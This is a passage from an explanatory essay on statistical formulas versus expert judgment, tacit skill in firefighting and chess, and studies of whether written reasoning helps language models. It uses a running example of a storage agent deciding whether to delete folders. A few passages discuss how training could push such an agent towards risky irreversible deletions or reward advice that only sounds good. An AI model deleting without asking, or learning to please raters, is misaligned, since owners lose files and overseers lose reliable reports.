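| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Formulas with random weights predicted better than the judges in four tasks and equally well in the fifth, where people learned to estimate values that the experimenters had assigned to ellipses by size, shape and shade. Equal weights beat the judges in all five tasks. They also beat fitted weights in the three tasks about students, which had only 90 or 111 cases for fitting the weights. With 861 psychiatric patients, fitted weights did best. Dawes advises having 15 to 20 cases for each predictor before trusting fitted weights over equal ones.

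Equal weights work because errors partly cancel. Suppose a company has three clues about whether someone needs a folder. Each clue correlates 0.3 with the truth and 0.2 with each of the others. If the clues are on a common scale, the correlation between their sum and the truth is

(0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3) / √(3 + 6 × 0.2) = 0.9 / 2.05 = 0.44

The sum does better than any single clue because each clue is wrong for partly different reasons. Moderate changes to the weights make little difference. For example, if X and Y are unrelated clues on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80.

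People choose the clues that go into a formula and know whether each one should raise or lower the estimate. Dawes thinks experts are good at this but bad at combining the clues. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients would live, but a formula that combined the features the same doctors had recorded did.

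None of these methods predicts students' futures well. One dean dismissed the difference between correlations of 0.4 and 0.2 by saying "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that accounting for 16 per cent of the variation is better than accounting for 4, and that much of the rest may be impossible to predict.

### Models of the experts

Companies often have no record of outcomes from which to fit a formula. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, showed that even then, a formula fitted to an expert's own judgments can improve on the expert. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had read the personality-test profiles of 861 patients and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Meehl had chosen this task because psychologists believed that the diagnosis depended on complicated patterns in the profile that a simple weighted sum would miss.

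Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 test scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the true diagnoses. The typical model's predictions had a correlation of 0.31 with the diagnosis, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist's ratings. Dawes reports that 26 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologists whose ratings they were fitted to. The result held when Goldberg fitted the models to a small set of cases and compared them with the psychologists on new ones.

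Goldberg's equations show where the improvement comes from:

psychologist's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

model's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Rₛ measures how closely the psychologist's ratings follow the model of that psychologist, and Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the true diagnosis. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C is the correlation between what each formula leaves unexplained, so it is positive when the psychologist sees real patterns that a weighted sum misses.

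For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. The first part of the psychologist's accuracy is then 0.24 and the second 0.05. The model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Switching to the model therefore gains 0.07 by weighing the same evidence the same way for every patient, and loses 0.05 of real insight that the formula doesn't capture. Goldberg attributes the psychologists' inconsistency to boredom, fatigue and distraction.

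Averaging removes much of the same inconsistency. The mean rating of all 29 psychologists correlated 0.35 with the diagnosis, slightly higher than the 0.33 for a model of that mean. A company could run an agent several times on one folder and average its estimates. Random differences between runs would largely cancel, but an error common to every run, such as overconfidence, would remain.

Dawes knew of only one published study in which judges did better than models of their own judgments. In it, 43 bank loan officers judged which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly, and the models 72 per cent. When Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios, most of the models did better than the officers they were based on. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 per cent of the firms correctly.

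### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to formulas. Suppose a formula gives a man a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so anyone who knows about the accident should overrule it. Similarly, the storage agent might find a note from the company's lawyers saying that nobody may delete the folder, which a rule based on the folder's age and owner would not account for.

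Meehl replied that professionals rarely have evidence as clear as a broken leg. They overrule formulas for weaker reasons too. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis and dropped it because it made obvious mistakes. Yet Dawes and Goldberg knew of no clinician who had done better. People notice a formula's absurd errors but rarely count the ordinary errors that clinicians make.

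In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied what happens when people can overrule a score. They used data from 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. People hired after the test was introduced stayed about a quarter longer. This mattered because the firms paid for several weeks of training and the median job lasted only 99 days.

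The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. On average, managers made 22 per cent of the exceptions they could have made. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with job stays 6 to 7 per cent shorter, or roughly six days on a median stay. If the managers' private knowledge had been good, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers.

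Some applicants whom a manager passed over were hired at the same place in a later month, which allowed a more direct comparison. Those who lost out to a red applicant stayed 12 to 14 per cent longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens who lost out to a yellow stayed about 4 per cent longer, though that estimate is imprecise. The managers did not appear to be trading long service for speed either. Where Hoffman and colleagues had figures for output per hour, exceptions were not associated with faster workers.

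The study was observational, so managers who often overruled the test may have differed in other ways from those who rarely did. The data also didn't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned the job down would appear to have ignored the test. The result held in hiring rounds with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely. The work was simple and solitary, and the managers usually did not supervise the people they hired. Human judgment may add more in complex work. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which reviewers of scientific proposals provided useful information beyond CVs and other measurable facts.

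Unlike these managers, the storage agent has an easy way to act on a doubt. A manager who overrules the test replaces one applicant with another, and may lose a good worker. An agent that doubts a rule's instruction to delete can ask first. Because the break-even risk is only about 0.2 per cent, asking is worthwhile even if just one such doubt in 494 is justified. If the rule says to ask and the agent deletes anyway, it has to be right at least 493 times out of 494. The hiring evidence is a good reason to forbid the agent from deleting when the rule says to ask, but a poor reason to forbid it from asking when the rule says to delete.

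### Fixed rules and improvised numbers

The experts who did worse than formulas had also written down numbers. Goldberg's psychologists placed every patient on a numerical scale, and the judges in Illinois and Oregon predicted students' grade averages. Writing a figure for each case did not make them weigh the evidence consistently. Kuncel and colleagues define a mechanical method as one "applied the same way for each decision". An agent that looks through a folder and writes "2 per cent" is therefore using the clinical method, however precise the figure.

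Expected value is a fixed formula only for the last step, combining probabilities with values. Using it does stop the agent from mentioning a 5,000-pound loss and then ignoring it. But the experiments on mechanical combination tested an earlier step, from clues to a prediction. An expected-value table shows only the result of that step, the 2 per cent, and not how the agent reached it. The models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment went wrong at this earlier step.

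A fixed rule can make decisions consistent without using any numbers. For example, "Ask before deleting anything you did not create" applies the same way to every folder. Stated estimates don't guarantee that consistency.

The company could use both judgment and a formula by having the agent gather the information and the formula combine it. For each folder, the agent might answer whether anyone has opened it in the past year, whether its owner still works there, whether other files link to it, and whether it contains anything that looks like a contract. The formula would add a point for each "yes". A language model can read an untidy folder and decide whether a document is a contract, which a simple formula can't do.

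Denver's police divided a harder decision in this way in 1974. The department wanted a new bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, and civil-liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Both sides were arguing for or against whole bullets. As Dawes recounts, the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and got three aims: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and sparing bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these points without having to say which was best. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each aim should count, so the psychologists weighted all three equally. The bullet that came out on top was better at stopping attackers than the one in use and less likely to injure, and the city council adopted it. (Only eight bullets were not clearly worse than some other, so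 any sensible weights would have picked one of those eight.)

A score from zero to four only ranks the folders, which is enough for most of the problems in this research but not for the agent's. In 1978 Remus and Jenicke objected that correlations don't reflect how serious different mistakes are. Dawes answered that most social choices are comparative. A university with 20 places, for example, can use a ranking to find the best 20 applicants. But the storage agent has to know whether the risk for one folder is above or below 0.2 per cent. A score of zero can't show that until someone has counted how often people needed folders with that score.

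The sample has to be large. If a company checks 1,500 typical folders with a score of zero and nobody needs any of them, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the risk is below 0.2 per cent. Checking 200 would not be enough, even if nobody needed any of those. A smaller sample is enough when less is at stake. If replacing the files cost 100 pounds instead of 5,000, deleting would be better than asking at any risk below 25 per cent, and 11 folders that nobody needed would be enough. So companies often have too few past cases to validate a formula for the decisions where they would most like one.

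A validated method doesn't have to be simple. If the company's records show that people need about one in 1,000 of the folders that an agent rates 0.1 per cent likely to be needed, the company can rely on that agent's estimates for similar folders, however the agent arrives at them. The company would have to check again whenever the model changes, but a points score stays the same as long as the new model answers the four questions in the same way.

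Kuncel and colleagues point out that when circumstances change, a weighted sum still works tolerably well unless one of its clues starts to predict the opposite, which they say nobody has observed in hiring. That could easily happen with files. Old folders are usually safe to delete, but if a tax authority asks for ten years of records, age becomes a sign that someone needs them. The company would then have to suspend the rule, or the agent would have to notice the request and ask.

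If the company has no outcome data yet, it could still apply Goldberg's method to the agent. It would collect the agent's stated risks for several hundred folders, fit a formula to them and use the formula from then on. The estimates would no longer shift with the wording of a prompt or the order of the options. But if the agent's stated risks are all a tenth of their true size, the formula's estimates will be too. The old experiments tested human judges, so they don't show how much a formula would improve on a current language model.

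Improvised estimates can still be useful later. Dawes advised clinicians to write down their predictions before they knew the outcomes, because people remember their successes and exceptions better than their failures. An agent's decision records would provide the same check if the company also recorded which folders people turned out to need. After a few thousand folders, the company could test the agent's estimates against a simple points score and keep whichever predicted better.

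## Skilled judgment that does not calculate

The psychologists, admissions staff and hiring managers who did worse than formulas were mostly predicting how strangers would turn out. Firefighters, nurses and chess players also judge quickly and seldom calculate, yet they often do very well. They use tacit judgment, which means choosing by trained recognition without comparing options in writing. If training has given an AI agent tacit judgment as good as theirs, making it fill in a table of expected values may add little.

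### How fire commanders decide

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), a study for the US Army, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult incident from start to finish. The interviewers then went back over it and asked, at each decision, what else the officer could have done. The officers seldom felt that they had chosen anything, though the researchers had expected to hear about hard choices.

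Klein developed the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. In this model, a commander first recognises a fire as a familiar type. Recognising it brings to mind what to aim for, which signs to watch, what should happen next and what usually works. In a routine case, the commander does what usually works. In a doubtful case, the commander imagines doing it at this scene and orders it if it seems likely to work. If the commander foresees a problem, they adjust the plan, and if no adjustment would fix it, they consider the next action that comes to mind.

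One commander did all this in under a minute. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from a sign support on a highway overpass while two firefighters held on to her. The standard rescue harness fastens from the front, and when he imagined turning her over to attach it, he saw that this would endanger her and his crew. A second kind of strap had the same drawback, and he couldn't find a simple way to adapt it. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can be buckled from behind, and he sent for one without having compared any two options.

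Stopping at the first workable option can mean missing a better one. In one rescue, a commander secured a woman with a belt made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat. She slipped out of it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. Chess experts can similarly overlook the best move when a familiar one also works, then find it once the familiar one is no longer possible. An expected-value table wouldn't prevent these mistakes if nobody had listed the better option.

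Recognition can also warn people of danger they can't explain. Another officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire, with little effect. The house was growing very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He attributed the decision to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water did not fit together as they normally would.

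Of the 156 decisions the researchers analysed, commanders made 127 (81 per cent) by recognising a familiar kind of situation. They compared options in 18 (just under 12 per cent) and had to invent a course of action in the other 11. Comparison was much more common in a week-long fire at an oil pumping station, which was unlike anything the local crews had handled. It accounted for 8 of the 22 decisions there, nearly always made in groups, against 10 of 134 elsewhere. Commanders may therefore turn to comparing options when they lack relevant experience.

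The exact shares depend on how the researchers counted. They treated a moment as a decision if they could find at least two options, including ones that only a foolish novice would consider, so the total includes many choices that no commander would have stopped to weigh. The officers were also recalling thoughts that lasted seconds, in a few cases more than five years later. The researchers inferred much of the classification from these accounts and did not measure whether different coders would agree. On the other hand, they always asked about deliberate comparison first, and the incidents seemed likely to involve hard choices. The study did not assess whether the decisions were correct, so it can't show that the commanders would have done worse with a table.

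### First moves in chess

Chess allows a better test because strong players and computers can grade every move. In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (1995), Klein, Wolf and colleagues asked players at two skill levels to think aloud about four positions. The first moves they thought of were much better than random legal moves, as the model predicts.

Later experiments suggest that first thoughts are most reliable among the very best players. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) gave 34 players 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list others and four more minutes to make a final choice. Masters did no better with the extra time, but players just below master level did. Raab, Klenk and colleagues repeated the test with 92 players who were weaker on average in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*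 (2026). These players' first moves were not significantly better than their later ones, and they ended up choosing the first move only 37 per cent of the time.

Experts can see a great deal at a glance. In an experiment reported in *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023), 63 strong players, some among the best in the world, looked at each position for five seconds and judged which side was ahead and by how much. Differences in skill accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in their errors. But the paper also describes an earlier study in which players at every level tended to improve on their first move in complex positions when they had five minutes to think. An agent with good first instincts might likewise gain from calculating when a case is complicated.

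### When experience produces skill

Experience also matters in firefighting. Klein (1995) reports in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* that lack of experience was by far the most common cause of the 25 poor decisions he examined. In some of the other cases, people had all the information they needed but explained away each warning sign in turn. A written record might help with that kind of error, because an overseer could see the warnings accumulate.

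But experience doesn't always produce skill. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain that he understood each one. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as certain afterwards. Kahneman later became known for his research on the errors of intuition, and Klein for research on its successes. After discussing their differences for several years, they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs that have a stable relationship with what happens next. People must also have enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

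A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance. Good poker players lose many hands, but they get better at recognising favourable bets. Predicting the prices of individual shares is hopeless, because the price already reflects any useful public information. Long-term political forecasting may be just as hopeless, since the experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

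Skilled people may not know which cues they use. Some nurses caring for newborn babies could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers took them through specific cases and identified the signs. Some of the signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of those in adults. If a hospital had required a written reason for every alarm, the nurses might have explained even their correct alarms poorly.

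People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment kind if its feedback is plentiful and accurate, and wicked if its feedback is misleading. One of his examples is a physician in the early twentieth century who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions usually came true.

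In 1992 James Shanteau reviewed which professions had produced real expertise. His list of successes included chess masters, test pilots, astronomers, livestock judges, grain inspectors and insurance analysts. His list of failures included stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they did some parts of their work well and others badly. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and poor at detecting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal. Fractionated expertise may explain why the Canadian intelligence analysts in Mandel and Barnes's study forecast so well, even though Shanteau had put their profession on his list of failures.

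Confidence is a poor guide to which judgments to trust, because a mistaken intuition can feel as compelling as a skilled one. Kahneman and Klein advise evaluating an intuition by looking at the environment and the person's history of learning in it. They also recommend a partial check called a premortem. Before a project starts, the team imagines that it has ended in disaster, and everyone spends two minutes writing down reasons why. An agent could do this before an irreversible deletion without estimating any probabilities.

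### Why the formula studies don't contradict this

Clinical psychologists, admissions officers and personnel selectors did worse than formulas in many studies, and all three are on Shanteau's list of failures. The cues they work with are weak, and their feedback is slow and incomplete. For example, a college never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done. A formula is consistent and can also use weak patterns that people miss. People usually find a strong cue themselves when feedback is quick. According to Kahneman and Klein, there is no case in the formula studies of clinicians missing a highly valid cue that the formula used.

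Formulas can also outperform people when a task is extremely predictable, as with automatic trains at airports, because people's attention occasionally lapses. Human skill is most useful between these extremes, where cues are good but situations vary too much for anyone to write a complete rule.

The two groups of researchers also used different standards. The formula studies compared experts with a statistical rule, but researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues. The best officer in a department could still predict less accurately than a formula. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, therefore include superior, reproducible performance in their account of expertise, which not all researchers do. Klein and colleagues did not test the commanders against a formula. A formula might predict more accurately how soon a roof will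 collapse, for example, but it would not have produced the idea of using a ladder belt.

### Rules that ignore information

Some successful rules use even less information than the formulas. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have studied one called take-the-best. Suppose an agent has to predict which of two folders somebody is more likely to need. It starts with the most reliable clue, perhaps whether anyone has opened the folder this month. If only one folder has been opened, the agent picks that one and ignores the remaining clues. If both or neither have been opened, it goes on to the next most reliable clue.

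In *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999), Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared a simple rule called take-the-best with multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together. They used 20 real-world problems, such as predicting which of two schools had the higher dropout rate. Regression got 77 per cent of the known cases right and take-the-best got 75. On new cases, take-the-best got 71 per cent right and regression got 68.

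Gigerenzer also cites a finance study that bears directly on expected value. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 methods of choosing investments from estimates of risk and return with the rule of dividing the money equally. None of the methods was consistently better than the equal split. The researchers calculated that, with 25 assets, the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data to outperform it.

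Estimation error explains both results. A method that uses more detail has more quantities to estimate from the same data. Suppose a company has 40 types of folder, with 25 past cases of each. People need 4 per cent of folders overall, and the true rate for each type is typically about 2 percentage points higher or lower. Estimating a separate rate for each type gives a typical error of √(0.038/25), or 3.9 percentage points, while using the overall rate for every type gives about 2.1 points. The separate estimates become more accurate once the company has more than about 90 cases of each type.

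Ignoring information therefore helps when data are scarce but wastes useful evidence when they are plentiful. Like the points score, take-the-best only ranks the folders.

Something similar may happen when a language model reasons at length from evidence it can't properly assess. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent unsure how reliable its evidence is should stop after a few of its best cues, as take-the-best does. Bogdan then varied how long seven language models reasoned about one-off forecasts, unfamiliar scenarios, open-ended dilemmas and strategic problems. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points but caused no such drop on matched questions with definite answers. The effect was clearest in the stronger open models. The two frontier models only tended in the same direction, and the two weakest showed no effect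 or the reverse. Accuracy is also hard to define for an open-ended dilemma, so the result is better evidence against reasoning at length by default than for any particular limit.

### Learned policies

The nearest equivalent to tacit judgment in an AI system is a learned policy, which maps situations to actions. Training adjusts the system over many examples until it tends to choose actions like those that turned out well. The resulting policy captures what those examples had in common, and the system can act on it without consulting them.

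Chess programs traditionally choose moves by searching through huge numbers of possible continuations. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to play without searching. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, a leading chess program, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced about 15 billion examples. The network learned to predict Stockfish's estimates and played whichever move it rated highest. In fast online games against people, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level.

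This network compared its options by expected value on every move, although people sometimes cite it as proof that skill needs no calculation. It learned to predict action values, which are estimates of how well each move will turn out. If a win is worth 1 and anything else 0, the chance of winning is an expected value. The network skipped the search, which Stockfish had already done while producing the training examples.

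The network's estimates were least useful when it was winning easily, because several moves would have almost the same predicted chance of winning and it could keep switching between them without finishing the game. The researchers had Stockfish choose the move in such cases. A storage agent that rated hundreds of folders at almost zero risk could have a similar problem, because the differences between its estimates might be too small to mean anything.

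Later research suggests that some chess networks also look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network inside another program, Leela Chess Zero. On a selected set of puzzles, they predicted the best move two turns later from the network's internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy. An agent may therefore be doing something like planning even if it writes nothing down.

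### What an agent's training can teach it

Chess is an exceptionally kind environment for training. The rules never change, the whole board is visible, and Stockfish can grade every legal move almost immediately. Programming comes fairly close. An agent can find out within seconds whether its code passes a set of tests, and developers can repeat this millions of times. But the tests may not cover whether the code is easy to maintain or whether users wanted the new feature. An agent trained this way could have fractionated expertise, with excellent judgment about passing tests but poor judgment about maintainability and what users want.

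Deleting files gives much worse feedback. If the agent asks first, it learns whether anyone needs the folder, but if it leaves the folder alone, it learns nothing. If it deletes the folder, it can't tell a disastrous deletion from a good one until somebody misses the files, which could be a year later during an audit.

Even quick and truthful feedback can encourage a bad habit when losses are rare. Suppose each folder has a 1 per cent chance of being needed, which makes asking the better choice. A batch of 50 folders has about a 60 per cent chance of containing none that anyone needs (0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605). In such a batch, each deletion earns 60 pounds and each question earns 50, so training on it would push the agent towards deleting. Occasional losses of 5,000 pounds outweigh this, but only if training includes enough folders for such losses to occur.

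A developer could create practice folders in which people need the files much more often. Fire commanders also learn partly from fires they have only imagined or discussed. But the agent will learn whatever cues the practice folders contain. If every important file in them has "contract" in its name, the agent may delete a real contract called "scan_0047".

Some agents will work in wicked environments, where feedback is misleading. Suppose a purchasing agent decides that a supplier is unreliable and orders less from it. The supplier then puts larger customers first and delivers late, so the agent's records appear to confirm its original judgment. Training on people's immediate ratings can also mislead an agent, by rewarding advice that sounds good before anyone has tried it.

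An overseer can't tell from an agent's fluency whether it had good training feedback for the task at hand. A model that has practised on a million programming problems may write just as smoothly about a folder of tax records. If the feedback was good and the agent reliably succeeds on new cases of the same kind, a written calculation may be unnecessary. If the feedback was poor, the agent's stated probability will probably be no better informed than its hunch, because both come from the same training. The company would then do better to have the agent ask before acting, and each answer would supply some of the missing feedback.

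## How writing out the reasoning changes the decision

Fire commanders and nurses usually explain their judgments afterwards, if at all. An agent that must state expected values has to explain its judgment before it acts, and doing so may change its decision. Psychologists have studied this effect in people for decades, and since 2024 researchers have given some of the same tests to language models.

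### When people give reasons

The best-known experiment, reported in Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), compared 49 students' ratings of five strawberry jams with those of expert tasters. Half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their degree subject. The correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.11 for students who had analysed their tastes and 0.55 for the others, according to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. Wilson and Schooler argue that people who look for reasons end up judging by poor criteria, perhaps because a jam's chunkiness is easier to describe than its flavour.

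In a second experiment, 243 students chose university courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course, which is close to filling in an expected-value table. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the choices of students who did neither. Evaluating all the attributes can also make the options seem more alike.

The jam result needs some caution. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have been explaining a fading memory. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, but five people are too few to prove much. It is also debatable whether students ought to like what experts like. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that reflecting on reasons isn't harmful in itself and might even leave people better informed.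 They argue only that it can have bad consequences. The students' ratings closely matched their written reasons, so a check for consistency between the two would have found nothing wrong, which matters for anyone who plans to audit an agent.

Describing a face can make it harder to recognise, an effect called verbal overshadowing. In a 1990 experiment by Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler, people watched a film of a bank robbery. Those who then described the robber were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than those who listed American states and capitals. Alogna and colleagues repeated the experiment in dozens of laboratories in 2014 and confirmed the effect, but found that its size depended heavily on timing. The drop was 4 points when people wrote the description straight after the film and 16 points when they wrote it 20 minutes later.

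The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis argued that people make complex choices better without conscious thought. In his 2006 car experiment, people read 40 facts about four fictional cars, one at a time and in random order. Some then thought about their choice for a few minutes while others solved anagrams. Sixty per cent of the anagram group chose the best car, but only 25 per cent of those who thought about it did, the same rate as random guessing. However, those who thought about it couldn't look back at the facts, as they could have with a written table.

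This result has not held up. Other laboratories often found no difference, and in 2015 another Dutch team, led by Mark Nieuwenstein, tested almost 400 people, varying the difficulty of the distraction, the amount of time and the level of complexity. About 60 per cent chose the best option whatever they did beforehand. The team's meta-analysis showed that the earlier evidence came from fairly small studies. People may judge a taste or recognise a face less well after putting it into words, but there is no good evidence that they choose a car better by not thinking about it.

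### Having to answer for the method

Participants in the jam experiment did not have to defend their reasons to a boss. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully when they know beforehand that they will have to explain how they reached a decision to a well-informed audience whose views they can't guess. People who are accountable only for results are more likely to defend earlier mistakes.

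Later research found that holding people accountable for their method does not always work best. Bart de Langhe and colleagues reported in 2011 that it improved judgments when each clue simply added to or subtracted from the answer, but gave no such advantage when the meaning of one clue depended on another. In a ten-month forecasting tournament that Welton Chang and colleagues described in 2017, forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their method, and the gap grew over time. Regular scoring probably helped the first group learn. A company can hold an AI agent accountable for both method and accuracy by scoring its decision records against what happened. It is uncertain whether the human findings apply to agents, though, because they come from people who cared what an audience thought of them.

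### Patterns that are hard to put into words

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) proposed that written reasoning might harm language models on the same tasks where deliberation harms people. They gave models versions of six such tasks, and a chain of thought significantly lowered performance on three. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes these three tasks: judging whether new strings of letters follow the same hidden rules as earlier ones, recognising a face among others that fit the same description, and learning to sort items into groups when some items break the pattern.

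The largest drop was 36 percentage points, on the letter strings. It came from comparing GPT-4o, which answered directly, with o1-preview, which always reasons first, so part of it may reflect other differences between the two models. The effects on the remaining three tasks were mixed. If deliberation hurts people on a task, that is a reason to test a model on the same task, but the model may not show the same effect.

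Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same problem over a wider range in *The Curse of CoT*. They gave 16 models a few examples of inputs and outputs, such as grids of symbols before and after some transformation, and asked for the output for a new input. Across nine sets of these puzzles, direct answers scored 5.1 percentage points (about a fifth) higher than answers after a chain of thought. More elaborate reasoning methods did even worse. On two sets where the researchers varied the number of examples, the gap widened as they added more.

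Writing out the reasoning lowered accuracy partly because it put more text between the examples and the answer. The researchers had six models recite Shakespeare's sonnets, or count down from numbers as high as 400, between reading the examples and answering. Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer, though on two sets of puzzles the filler lowered it less than the models' own reasoning did. When the researchers moved the reasoning in front of the examples, accuracy recovered substantially but stayed below that of direct answers.

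The models were also worse at working out a rule than at applying one they had been given. On one set, in which they translated commands into an invented code, they got 17 per cent of cases right after a chain of thought, but they both found the rule and applied it in only 5 per cent. So they often wrote down the wrong rule and still gave the right answer, apparently because they had picked up the pattern without being able to express it. Models trained to reason at length had the same problem. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 27 per cent on three sets, while Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 28 per cent answering directly. The reasoning models as a group generated about 40 times as much text.

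Suppose a company's prompt shows the storage agent ten past folders and whether anyone needed each one. If the agent must write a theory of what makes a folder important before it estimates the risk of a new one, it may settle on a poor theory and follow it. It could instead write its estimate first and its reasons afterwards.

Results for newer models vary more. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual letters, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.90 without thinking and 0.82 with it when given one example. Thinking made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B's score. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped models see what a speaker really meant, but sometimes led them to abandon a correct first answer on trick questions about wording or physics. For questions about what other people believe, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that moderate reasoning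 worked best and that very long reasoning tended to accompany wrong answers, though models may simply reason longest about the questions they find hardest. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer.

Agents can also go wrong by reasoning about something they could have looked up. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes several failures by a coordinating agent that appeared only when it was allowed to think. In one case, it got a computation wrong by reasoning through it without running the code that would have given the answer. In another, it searched for confirmation of a strong belief it already held about part of the problem instead of searching for the answer. In a third, it decided that an online document was inaccessible and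 gave up without searching. A storage agent could likewise reason about whether a folder's owner has probably left the company instead of checking the staff directory.

### Biases that survive longer thinking

People who favour written calculation often hope that it will remove bias. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 management decisions, each written in two versions, one neutral and one with an irrelevant feature added. The added feature might be a number that has no bearing on the estimate, in which case a model shows anchoring if its answers shift towards that number. Seven models from four families answered every problem repeatedly, for 12,350 calls in all, and Kraishan varied how much the reasoning models were allowed to think.

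The reasoning models were no less biased than matched models that didn't reason, and no model's bias reliably fell as it reasoned more. All seven models shifted their answers toward irrelevant numbers in the prompt, by an average of 16 per cent of the scale. Asking a model to repeat every number in the prompt before answering reduced this anchoring effect by about a tenth. The reduction appeared on all five anchoring problems, but five problems are too few to rule out chance.

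Kraishan found other biases that were the reverse of people's. Rewording a choice in terms of gains or losses shifted the models' choices in the opposite direction, and the models leaned away from loss aversion, the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Kraishan suggests that the models may have learned to maximise expected value without regard to risk. That would fit Mikaelson and colleagues' experiments, in which the newer models treated stories as bare gambles.

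The amount of reasoning varied little in this study. GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 tokens (short pieces of text) on average whatever limit Kraishan set, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 on any problem. Much longer reasoning might work better. But if the last decision record gave an estimate of 5 per cent for a similar folder, the agent's next estimate could shift towards that number, and a longer explanation can't be relied on to prevent this.

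Thinking does not reliably make a model more sceptical. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B with thinking on and off. Sources with spurious numbers influenced the models almost as much as sources with a plausible method, and thinking did not correct this.

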